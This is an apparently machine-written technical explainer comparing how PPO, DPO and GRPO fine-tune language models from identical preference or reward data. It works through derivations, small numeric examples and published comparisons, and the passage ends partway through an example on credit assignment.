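# PPO, DPO and GRPO trained on identical preference or reward data

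## How do PPO, DPO and GRPO learn from the same judgements?

A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers then usually fine-tune it on example answers. Finally, they train it on judgements of answers, such as which of two answers a person prefers, what score a grading network gives, or whether the result of a sum is correct. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) are three algorithms for this last stage. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games; language-model developers adopted it later. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed DPO as a simpler substitute. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a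 paper on mathematical reasoning from the developer DeepSeek, introduced GRPO as a variant of PPO that needs fewer computing resources.

PPO, DPO and GRPO can all start from the same model and the same judgements. They differ in how they use the judgements to update the model and in what else they need.

### Policies, preferences and rewards

In this setting the language model is a policy, a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. A policy with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Because the model writes token by token, this probability is the product of each token's probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. Developers also keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, to limit how far the policy moves from it.

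The example for all three algorithms is the prompt "What is 17 × 6?" with four possible answers. The scores are invented.

| Answer | Text | Reward model's score | Program's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "10 × 6 is 60 and 7 × 6 is 42, so 17 × 6 is 102." | 2 | 1 |
| B | "102." | 1 | 1 |
| C | "About 100." | 0 | 0 |
| D | "17 × 6 is 112." | −1 | 0 |

People find it easier to compare answers than to put numbers on them, so the raw material is often a preference pair: two answers to one prompt, with a mark on the one that the annotator chose. The usual way to get from pairs to scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of choosing $y_w$ over $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose") depends on the two scores as follows:

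$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

How often an annotator would prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. With the scores in the table, an annotator would prefer A to D about 95% of the time (a gap of 3) and A to B about 73% (a gap of 1). Adding ten points to all four scores would not change either percentage.

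A reward model is a network $r_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, that estimates these hidden scores. It is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that puts out a single number. Developers train it on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of preference pairs by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(g_\phi)\big], \qquad g_\phi = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l),$$

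where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the data and $g_\phi$ is the gap between the two answers' scores. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. Once trained, the network can score any answer, including answers that no annotator ever saw.

The policy should then earn high scores without moving too far from the reference model. The standard statement of this aim is the KL-penalised objective:

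$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence term measures how far the policy's distribution has moved, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy among answers that the reward model scores accurately, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. When a program can check the answer, as it can for a sum, the program's score, called a verifiable reward, replaces $r_\phi$, and no reward model is needed.

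### One step of PPO

A PPO step begins with the policy writing an answer. Suppose it writes answer A and the reward model scores it at 2. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, a comparison of the two algorithms from the Allen Institute for AI, set out how this single number becomes a reward for every token. The score goes to the last token only. Each token, the last included, also carries its share of the KL penalty:

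$$r_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} r_\phi(x,y) & \text{if } t = |y| \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer.

A second network, the critic $V_\psi$, predicts from the prompt and the unfinished answer how much reward is still to come. The advantage of a token is the reward that did follow minus the critic's prediction:

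$$A_t = G_t - V_\psi(x, y_{<t}), \qquad G_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} r_{t'}$$

If the critic predicted 0.5 for this prompt, the first token of answer A has an advantage of 1.5. The KL penalty is zero at the start because the policy and reference model are the same. If the policy had written answer D instead, the first token's advantage would be −1.5. In practice, implementations use generalised advantage estimation, which mixes the actual return with the critic's later predictions to reduce noise. The critic learns alongside the policy by minimising the squared difference between $V_\psi$ and $G_t$.

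PPO then changes the policy so as to lower this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \min\Big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\Big)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The old policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that generated the answer. PPO replaces it at every new batch, while the reference model normally stays fixed. The ratio $\rho_t$ measures how much more or less probable a token has become since the answer was generated, and the clip function limits that ratio to between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. If $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a token had a probability of 0.30, the objective stops improving once the probability rises to 0.36 for a positive advantage or falls to 0.24 for a negative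 one. Because the formula takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, a change in the wrong direction still lowers the objective by the full amount.

The clip exists because PPO was designed to make several updates on one batch of samples, which can push the policy much too far. In their 2017 tests on seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues scored a random policy at 0 and the best result at 1. PPO with $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82, and the same algorithm with neither clip nor penalty averaged −0.39. These results may not carry over to language models, where many runs make just one update per batch. The ratio is then exactly 1 when the update is computed, so the clip has no effect.

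Of the four answers, PPO has used only A, which the policy wrote itself, and how far A's score was above or below the expected score. It has not directly compared A with any other answer.

### One step of DPO

DPO starts from a pair that is already in the dataset. Say that A is the chosen answer and D the rejected one. The policy writes nothing during the step. There is no separate reward model and no critic, because Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the KL-penalised objective so that the policy itself supplies the score. This implicit reward is

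$$\hat{r}_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

up to a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's. Put the implicit reward where $r_\phi$ stood in the reward model's loss, and the result is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat{r}_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

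This is an ordinary logistic loss with the policy's log-probabilities as inputs. Its gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, weighting each pair by $\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat{r}_\theta(x,y_w)\big)$.

Before the first update, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero, the loss is $\log 2$ (about 0.69) and the factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ in the weight is 0.5. If training then raises the log-probability of A by 2 and lowers that of D by 3, with $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards become 0.2 and −0.3, a margin of 0.5. The implied probability that an annotator would choose A rises to 62%, and the factor falls to 0.38. A pair that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin contributes almost nothing to the gradient. According to Rafailov and colleagues, a version without this weighting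 could make the model degenerate.

In the example, DPO uses only the fact that A beat D. It does not use the three-point gap in the table, and it uses B and C only if the dataset has other pairs that contain them.

### One step of GRPO

GRPO keeps PPO's sampling and clipping and removes the critic, which is usually about as large as the policy itself and takes up much memory. *DeepSeekMath* adds that a critic is hard to train for this job, since the reward model usually scores only the last token while the critic has to be accurate at every one. GRPO gets its baseline from other answers to the same prompt. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_G$, each receives a reward $r_i$, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

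$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation. Let the group be our four answers. The reward model's scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.12, so the advantages are 1.34 for A, 0.45 for B, −0.45 for C and −1.34 for D. Every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1 + \dots + J_G}{G}\right], \qquad J_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big\{\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\Big) - \beta\, D_{i,t}\Big\},$$

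where $J_i$ is the contribution of answer $i$, summed over its tokens, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and over groups sampled from the old policy. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is PPO's, for token $t$ of answer $i$. The KL penalty has moved out of the reward and into the loss as a separate term, $D_{i,t} = u - \log u - 1$, where $u$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. The average of this quantity over sampled tokens equals the KL divergence, and it never falls below zero. The DeepSeek team sampled 64 answers to each question, set $\beta$ to 0.04 and made a single update after each round of sampling.

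GRPO uses all four answers, but their scores matter only relative to the group. The group's size determines how much of the information in the scores GRPO keeps. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out that in a group of two, only the order of the rewards matters. For example, A and D score 2 and −1, while A and B score 2 and 1, but both groups give advantages of +1 and −1. With two answers, GRPO therefore uses the same information as a preference pair.

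GRPO is also linked to DPO when the reward is simply right or wrong. The program's check gives A and B an advantage of +1 and C and D an advantage of −1. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that in this case, without the clip, GRPO's gradient is a positively weighted average over all pairs of a right and a wrong answer, which here are A over C, A over D, B over C and B over D. Each pair contributes the same kind of term as in DPO, pushing the better answer up and the worse one down. DPO's weight on a pair shrinks as the policy learns to rank it correctly, while GRPO's depends on how many answers in the group were right. The theorem covers the direction of the gradient for a given set of answers, not where those answers come from.

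The GRPO used in recent papers often differs somewhat from the 2024 algorithm. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains on mathematics with a rule-based check, leaves out the KL term. Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research*, a newsletter review of training methods, reports that many researchers drop this term for verifiable rewards because there is no reward model to over-optimise against. According to *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025), the standard loss in common software packages also divides by the total number of tokens in the group, whereas the original divides each answer by its own length. Two papers on "GRPO" may therefore use different losses, and a comparison with PPO or DPO holds only for the version tested.

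### On-policy and offline training

PPO and GRPO are on-policy algorithms, which means they train on answers that the current policy, or a very recent copy of it, has just written. DPO in its original form is offline and trains on a fixed set of answers, which need not come from the model being trained. UltraFeedback, a preference dataset that Ivison and colleagues used, contains answers from models as different as GPT-4 and Falcon-40B, while the policy they trained was Tülu 2 13B. Rafailov and colleagues recognised this mismatch and advised developers to fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers first when the model that wrote the pairs is not available.

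However, DPO can also train on new answers. Developers can have the policy write them, have a reward model or a program judge them, form pairs and apply the same loss. This is called online DPO, or iterative DPO when done in rounds. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes a semi-online version, in which the copy of the model that writes the answers is updated only occasionally. A comparison of DPO with PPO can therefore be a test of two losses, of old answers against new ones, or of both.

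PPO and GRPO do not need new human judgements for each new answer, because a reward model or a program labels it. The reward model usually stays frozen. DeepSeek's researchers also tried an iterative version of GRPO, in which they repeatedly retrained the reward model on the policy's latest answers, with 10% of older data mixed in. Because the reward model changes, this experiment does not hold the judgements constant.

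### Three meanings of "identical data"

Studies that hold the data constant across these algorithms do so at different points in the chain from judgement to update.

Some researchers give each algorithm the same preference pairs. DPO trains on the pairs directly, while PPO and GRPO train on scores from a reward model that was trained only on those pairs. Ivison and colleagues compared DPO and PPO this way, cutting the larger datasets to 60,908 examples and taking PPO's prompts from the same dataset as the pairs. They note that the two algorithms then have equal amounts of labelled data, but PPO also trains on answers that the policy generates during training. PPO made one pass over the prompts and generated one new answer for each, which comes to an estimated 61,000 answers from outside the dataset, all scored by the reward model. DPO made three passes over the original pairs. Generating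 answers took up more than 95% of PPO's training time.

The tuning also differed. After pilot runs, the team settled on a $\beta$ of 0.01 for DPO and 0.05 for PPO, with different learning rates. Tuning each algorithm separately is reasonable, since a setting that suits one may work badly for another, but it means the two models differ in more than the loss. PPO also uses a reward model, which starts from a pretrained language model and draws on that model's knowledge to score new answers. A reward model larger than the policy can therefore bring in knowledge that DPO has no way to use, even when it is trained on the same pairs.

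Other studies hold the reward model constant and let it label new answers for every algorithm. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained with PPO, GRPO and DPO using 7,500 prompts and one publicly available reward model, and sampled the DPO pairs from the policy. This removes the difference between old and fresh answers, but the algorithms still use the scores differently. If a policy writes our four answers and DPO trains only on the best and the worst, it discards B and C and the size of every score gap, although B and C took as much compute to generate and score as the other two. GRPO would train on all four. The number of answers per prompt also matters, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, reports that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than earlier reward-model training did. Once the policies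 begin to diverge, the shared reward model also scores different answers for each algorithm.

A third group of studies holds a verifiable reward constant. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) includes a small comparison in which PPO and GRPO trained the same 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with a reward of 0.9 times accuracy plus 0.1 times correct format. This is the cleanest of the three designs because a program computes the reward, so the scores are free of errors of taste and do not drift as the policy changes. However, the scores reflect less about an answer than an annotator's judgement can. In our example, an annotator may well prefer the worked answer A to the bare "102.", but the program gives both a 1.

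Even here the algorithms do not learn from the same prompts. If all four answers to a question are correct, GRPO's advantages are all zero and the group provides no learning signal, as Interconnects notes. DPO cannot form a pair because there is no wrong answer to reject. PPO can still learn, because if its critic predicted 0.8, a reward of 1 leaves an advantage of 0.2. Likewise, when every answer is wrong, only PPO can learn from the rewards. Two runs on the same problem set can therefore learn from different problems, depending on how hard the problems are for the model.

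Not every comparison fits one of these designs. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compared DPO, trained on pairs of the starting model's answers, with GRPO, trained on fresh answers. A rule that checked the final answer labelled DPO's pairs, while GRPO's answers were scored by a reward model that had learned from that rule. Both sets of judgements therefore came from the same rule, but they took different forms and covered different answers. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes GRPO as replacing the reward model with a rule, which fits much of its later use but not these original experiments.

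Researchers disagree about what a fair comparison must hold equal. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *DDO-RM*, a preprint with experiments on one small model, argue that DPO is not a same-information baseline for a method that has a reward model. They think a fair baseline would use the same reward model, the same prompts and a matched budget of generated answers. Ivison and colleagues count only labels and treat the extra answers as part of PPO. The right standard depends on the question. A developer who has bought a set of preference pairs and wants the best model from it should count labels, since generating new answers requires only computing time. Someone studying the effect of the loss itself needs the stricter test, because otherwise the 61,000 new answers could account for the entire gap between DPO and PPO.

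## Should identical data produce identical models?

Under ideal conditions, PPO and DPO should produce the same model from the same preference pairs, because both optimise the KL-penalised objective, which has a single best policy for any given reward. GRPO in its original form generally converges to a different policy, even with identical rewards.

### The optimum that PPO and DPO share

For a single prompt, the two parts of the objective combine into one average over the policy's answers:

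$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution over answers, except that its values do not add up to 1. Dividing by their sum, $Z(x)$, gives a proper distribution:

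$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

The objective then equals $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$.

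Suppose the model has only two possible answers to "What is 17 × 6?", the correct "102" and the wrong "112". The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, the rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 1. The correct answer's weight is $0.5e \approx 1.36$ and the wrong answer's is 0.5, so $\pi^*$ gives the correct answer a probability of 1.36/1.86, or about 0.73. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, that probability would be above 0.9999. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proves, for a version without a reference model, that all the probability goes to the answer with the highest reward as the penalty vanishes. For any positive $\beta$, answers with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model.

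To get from here to DPO, solve the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term is DPO's implicit reward, and the second cancels when DPO compares two answers to the same prompt. This avoids computing $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer that is infeasible to calculate for a language model. Minimising the DPO loss therefore fits a reward to the pairs and finds the optimal policy for that reward in one step, whereas PPO needs two.

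### Conditions for agreement

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) turn this derivation into a theorem in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They compare DPO with the two-stage method, in which developers train a reward model on the pairs and then optimise a policy against it. The two methods have the same optima if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of scores, the networks can represent the best policies, and optimisation is exact in both.

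The theorem holds even when the pairs cover few answers, but it concerns the whole set of optimal policies, which can be large. If no pair includes a certain answer, the data do not determine its score, and many policies fit equally well. PPO and DPO can then reach different policies in the set. The set shrinks to one policy only with enough coverage. Another proof, under different assumptions, shows that DPO admits policies that PPO does not.

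PPO and DPO can agree even if the labels do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, as long as PPO's reward model learns from the same labels. But neither algorithm can recover the annotators' actual scores unless the labels do follow it. Swamy and colleagues note that this assumption is unreasonable for labels pooled from many raters. For example, annotators might choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C only 60% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the first two figures imply that A should beat C about 99% of the time, so no three scores fit all the labels. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO still has a unique optimum for such preferences, but that optimum generally has no closed formula and depends on how the pairs are sampled. If a dataset contains many comparisons of A with C, the optimum will fit the 60% better and the other two figures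 worse. A reward model trained on the same pairs would make the same compromise.

Real training runs most obviously fail to meet the condition of full optimisation. Developers stop after a few passes over the data, and they often choose a different $\beta$ for each algorithm, as Ivison and colleagues did. For two answers with equal reference probabilities and a reward gap of 0.1, the optimal policy under their settings would choose the higher-reward answer with probability 0.99995 for DPO and 0.88 for PPO, so the two algorithms had different target policies even in theory.

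### When the better answer always wins

The two-answer example shows how much depends on noise in the labels. Let $p$ be the probability that the DPO policy gives to "102". With $\beta = 1$ and equal reference probabilities, the policy's implied probability that an annotator would choose "102" is also $p$. If annotators choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for rewards of 1 and 0, they mark "102" as the better answer 73% of the time, and DPO's average loss is

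$$\mathcal{L}(p) = -0.73\log p - 0.27\log(1-p).$$

This is lowest at $p = 0.73$, which is also PPO's optimum. The optimum is no higher because 27% of the labels favour the wrong answer.

If the annotators always choose "102", the loss becomes $-\log p$, which keeps falling as $p$ approaches 1. The log-probability ratio between the two answers grows without limit, so DPO has no finite optimum. A larger $\beta$ leaves $p$ closer to the reference model's 0.5 at a given loss, but it does not create a finite optimum, because the loss can always fall further. Azar and colleagues pointed out this weakness in 2023 in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*.

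A reward model trained on such labels has a similar flaw, since it can always lower its loss by widening the gap between the two responses' scores. But its training stops at a finite gap, so the KL penalty still constrains the policy when PPO optimizes it against those scores. DPO has no second stage in which the penalty could take effect.

The difference is largest with a verifiable reward. PPO can use the program's scores of 1 and 0 directly, and its optimal probability for the correct answer stays at 0.73. Pairs built from those scores always mark the correct answer as chosen, so DPO pushes that probability towards 1. The two methods therefore have different targets even though they use the same judgements, and how close DPO gets to 1 depends on the learning rate and the number of passes.

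### Where GRPO settles

Milan Vojnovic and Se-Young Yun work out GRPO's targets in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*. They ignore the clip and look for stationary policies, meaning policies that GRPO's update leaves unchanged. Let $\bar{A}(y)$ be the average advantage that answer $y$ would receive in groups sampled from the policy. Because the advantages in any group add up to zero, their condition simplifies to

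$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{1 - \bar{A}(y)/\beta}$$

for every answer that keeps a positive probability. In the shared optimum, the factor on the reference probability is an exponential of the reward. Here it is one divided by one minus the scaled advantage. The denominator has to stay positive, so no answer can have an average advantage of $\beta$ or more.

Part of the departure comes from the penalty. DeepSeek's penalty term has the right average value because the answers come from the policy, but its gradient is computed as if those answers were fixed. Vojnovic and Yun show that this gives the gradient of the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, instead of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. They say it is unclear whether the DeepSeek team intended this.

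The rest comes from dividing by the standard deviation. In a very large group, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards approach the policy's own mean reward and standard deviation, $\sigma(\pi)$. Dividing the rewards by $\sigma(\pi)$ has the same effect on the stationary policy as multiplying $\beta$ by $\sigma(\pi)$. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and the policy answers correctly with probability $p$, then $\sigma(\pi) = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5 and only about 0.1 when $p$ is 0.99, so the effective penalty weakens as the policy becomes more certain. The division also removes the scale of the rewards. In the two-answer example, raising the better reward from 1 to 2 would move the shared optimum from 0.73 to 0.88 but would not change GRPO's stationary policy.

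For that example, the large-group condition reduces to

$$\beta\,(p - 0.5) = \sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, squaring both sides gives $2p^2 - 2p + 0.25 = 0$. The root above 0.5 is $p = (2+\sqrt{2})/4$, or about 0.85. GRPO therefore settles at 0.85, whereas PPO would settle at 0.73 with the same rewards, reference model and $\beta$.

Groups of two give another result. The correct answer has an advantage of 1 if its partner is wrong and 0 if both are correct, so its average advantage is $1-p$. The condition becomes $p^2 = 0.5$, so $p$ is about 0.71. In general, an answer's average advantage in groups of two is the probability that it beats a random answer from the policy minus the probability that it loses, which is why the paper likens the case to methods that learn from pairwise preferences. The case corresponds to the reward part of Nash learning from human feedback, which defines the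 best policy by its win rate against other policies and does not need a score for each answer.

Vojnovic and Yun also consider versions of GRPO with a corrected penalty, whose gradient is that of the usual KL divergence, and versions without the division. Applied to the example, their formulas give these probabilities of the correct answer:

| Version of GRPO | Original penalty | Corrected penalty |
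|---|---|---|
| Large groups, with division by the standard deviation | 0.85 | 1 |
| Groups of two, with division | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Large groups, without division | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Correcting the penalty alone moves large-group GRPO further from the shared optimum, because dividing by a shrinking standard deviation makes the reward term outweigh the penalty. Correcting the penalty and removing the division together restore 0.73. Groups of two also reach 0.73, but only because of the chosen rewards. With rewards of 2 and 0, they would stay at 0.73, while large groups without the division would rise to the new shared optimum of 0.88.

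GRPO does not always go further than PPO. At DeepSeek's $\beta$ of 0.04, the shared optimum gives the wrong answer a probability of about one in 70 billion, compared with one in 2,500 for large-group GRPO and one in 51 for groups of two. All three policies are almost always right, so the choice of formula would barely affect measured accuracy.

The gap can be much wider when the reference model rarely finds the correct answer. If the reference model's probability of a correct answer is 0.1% and $\beta$ is 1, that probability rises to 0.27% under the shared optimum and to 50% under the large-group formula. Reaching 50% requires groups large enough to include a correct answer regularly, and at the start of training a group of 64 would contain one only about 6% of the time.

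Many recent GRPO runs leave out the KL term, which removes the difference between PPO and GRPO in how far the trained model should move from the reference model. Both objectives are then highest when all the probability is on the answers with the highest reward. If several answers share that reward, the objective doesn't determine how the probability divides among them, whereas a KL penalty would preserve the reference model's proportions. Two runs without the penalty can therefore both earn the maximum reward and still produce models that write different answers.

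### Is GRPO a form of DPO?

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, argue that GRPO is "secretly" DPO. For rewards of 1 and 0, they rewrite GRPO's objective for one group, without the KL term, as

$$\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}\,\Big[\text{mean over correct answers} - \text{mean over wrong answers}\Big],$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of correct answers in the group and each mean is over the clipped probability ratios. Raising this quantity makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely, which is also what DPO does with a chosen and a rejected answer. Wu and colleagues attribute the remaining differences mainly to where the answers and the labels come from.

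In this view, the group mainly serves to supply contrasts, and a precise estimate of the average reward matters less. A model's correct and wrong answers to the same prompt have much in common, so their gradients tend to be correlated. Subtracting one from the other cancels some of the shared noise. If the correlation is $\rho$, the best weighting multiplies the gradient's variance by $1-\rho^2$. A group of two should then be enough, even though it estimates the average reward very poorly.

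To test this, the team trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using groups of 2 or 16 answers. The small groups used 0.15 million answers in total and the large groups 1.2 million. On five mathematics benchmarks, the models trained with groups of 2 kept 98.1% of the average performance of those trained with groups of 16, in 21% of the training time. The small loss was fairly consistent, with groups of 16 achieving higher mean accuracy in 19 of 25 comparisons. The largest gap was 4.85 points, for the 7-billion-parameter model on AMC 2023, a set of competition problems.

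These results support the claim about group size but do not show that GRPO and DPO produce the same model, since none of the runs used DPO. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) reports a gap between a GRPO variant and DPO and says it partly contradicts the equivalence. But the GRPO variant was trained on fresh answers and DPO on fixed pairs, a difference that Wu and colleagues allow for.

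The two theoretical papers on GRPO are also more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Wu and colleagues prove that the average advantage in large groups is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ times that in groups of two. They treat this factor as a design choice and leave the KL term out of their analysis because, they say, it does not alter the core behaviour. With a KL term, however, the same factor moves the stationary policy from 0.71 to 0.85. Without the term, groups of 2 and of 16 favour the same final policy in the example, and the factor only changes how much training concentrates on very hard and very easy questions. The factor is about 10 at $p = 0.01$ and 2 at $p = 0.5$.

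The theorem in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* has a similar limit, because it covers only the direction in which GRPO and DPO push each pair. Where training ends also depends on the weights of the pairs and on any opposing push, which comes from labels that favour the wrong answer in DPO and from the KL term in GRPO. The claim of equivalence is strongest when neither is present, such as when a program assigns the labels and there is no KL term. Both algorithms then drive the correct answer in the example towards a probability of 1.

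### Why reinforcement learning may still do better

If DPO and the two-stage route have the same optima, the success of PPO-style training is puzzling. A reward model trained on a set of pairs cannot contain more information about the annotators than the pairs do, and sampling answers from the policy adds none. Yet *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports a clear advantage for online training in an experiment built to match the theorem. Researchers trained small open models from the 2023 Pythia family to summarise Reddit posts. The reward model and the policy started from the same checkpoint and used the same human preferences, and every run used the DPO loss. In the online runs, the policy wrote 25 answers to each prompt, and the reward model's highest- and lowest-ranked answers formed a new training pair.

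GPT-4o compared the summaries with ones written by people. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, offline DPO won 49.7% of comparisons, and a second pass over the data raised this to 52.2%. Online DPO from the same starting model won 56.1% with as many gradient steps as one pass of offline DPO. After a round of online training, the offline DPO model won 59.3%, without new human labels.

Swamy and colleagues attribute this to a gap between generation and verification. Judging a summary is often simpler than writing one, and neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so the reward model can learn a good rule from limited data. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for such simple rules, while DPO searches all policies the network can express. The theorem about shared optima still holds, but the two methods need different amounts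 of data to find a good policy.

If this is right, online training should lose its advantage over offline training when judging is as hard as writing. In one test, the team reduced the task to two-word summaries, and online training improved the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In another, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary that the model cannot see. Online training scored 0.352 and offline DPO 0.354. In a separate experiment, a reward model much smaller than the policy selected the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that the judging rule is simple.

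Both tests came out as predicted, but other explanations could also account for the results. A reward model cannot learn to predict overlap with a hidden text very well, so any theory in which online training depends on an accurate reward model would predict the same null result. The two-word task also replaced human labels with GPT-4o's. The team tested five other explanations, including better regularisation and easier optimisation, and concluded that these do not fully explain the results, but conceded that they are hard to rule out completely. All the evidence comes from small models on variants of one task, and none of it tests PPO's or GRPO's own loss.

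When the reward comes from a program that checks each new answer, every check adds information that the original preference pairs did not contain. PPO and GRPO can then do better than DPO trained on a fixed dataset, even if judging answers is no easier to learn than writing them, because the program's method of judging does not have to be learned.

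## Which parts of an answer does each algorithm reward?

A program that grades a maths solution usually checks only the final result, and an annotator who chooses between two solutions does not mark which sentence decided the choice. The algorithm has to divide one judgement among perhaps hundreds of tokens, a problem called credit assignment. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* attributes this difficulty to sparse rewards, because every token before the last earns zero whether or not it was a good choice. PPO, GRPO and DPO divide the judgement differently, so they can reward or penalise different tokens even when the data are identical.

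One example problem is "A ticket costs £12 and children pay half. What do two adults and three children pay after a 10% discount?" The policy writes a correct solution and a wrong one, and both begin with the same two steps.

| Step | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A child's ticket costs 12 ÷ 2 = £6. | A child's ticket costs 12 ÷ 2 = £6. |
| 2 | Two adults pay 2 × 12 = £24. | Two adults pay 2 × 12 = £24. |
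| 3 | Three children pay 3 × 6 = £18. | Three children pay 3 × 6 = £16. |
| 4 | Together that is 24 + 18 = £42. | Together that is 24 + 16 = £40. |
| 5 | Less 10%, they pay £37.80. | Less 10%, they pay £36. |

The program gives the correct solution a reward of 1 and the wrong one a reward of 0. The wrong solution's only mistake is in step three. Steps four and five do valid arithmetic on a wrong number, so ideally only step three would lose probability.

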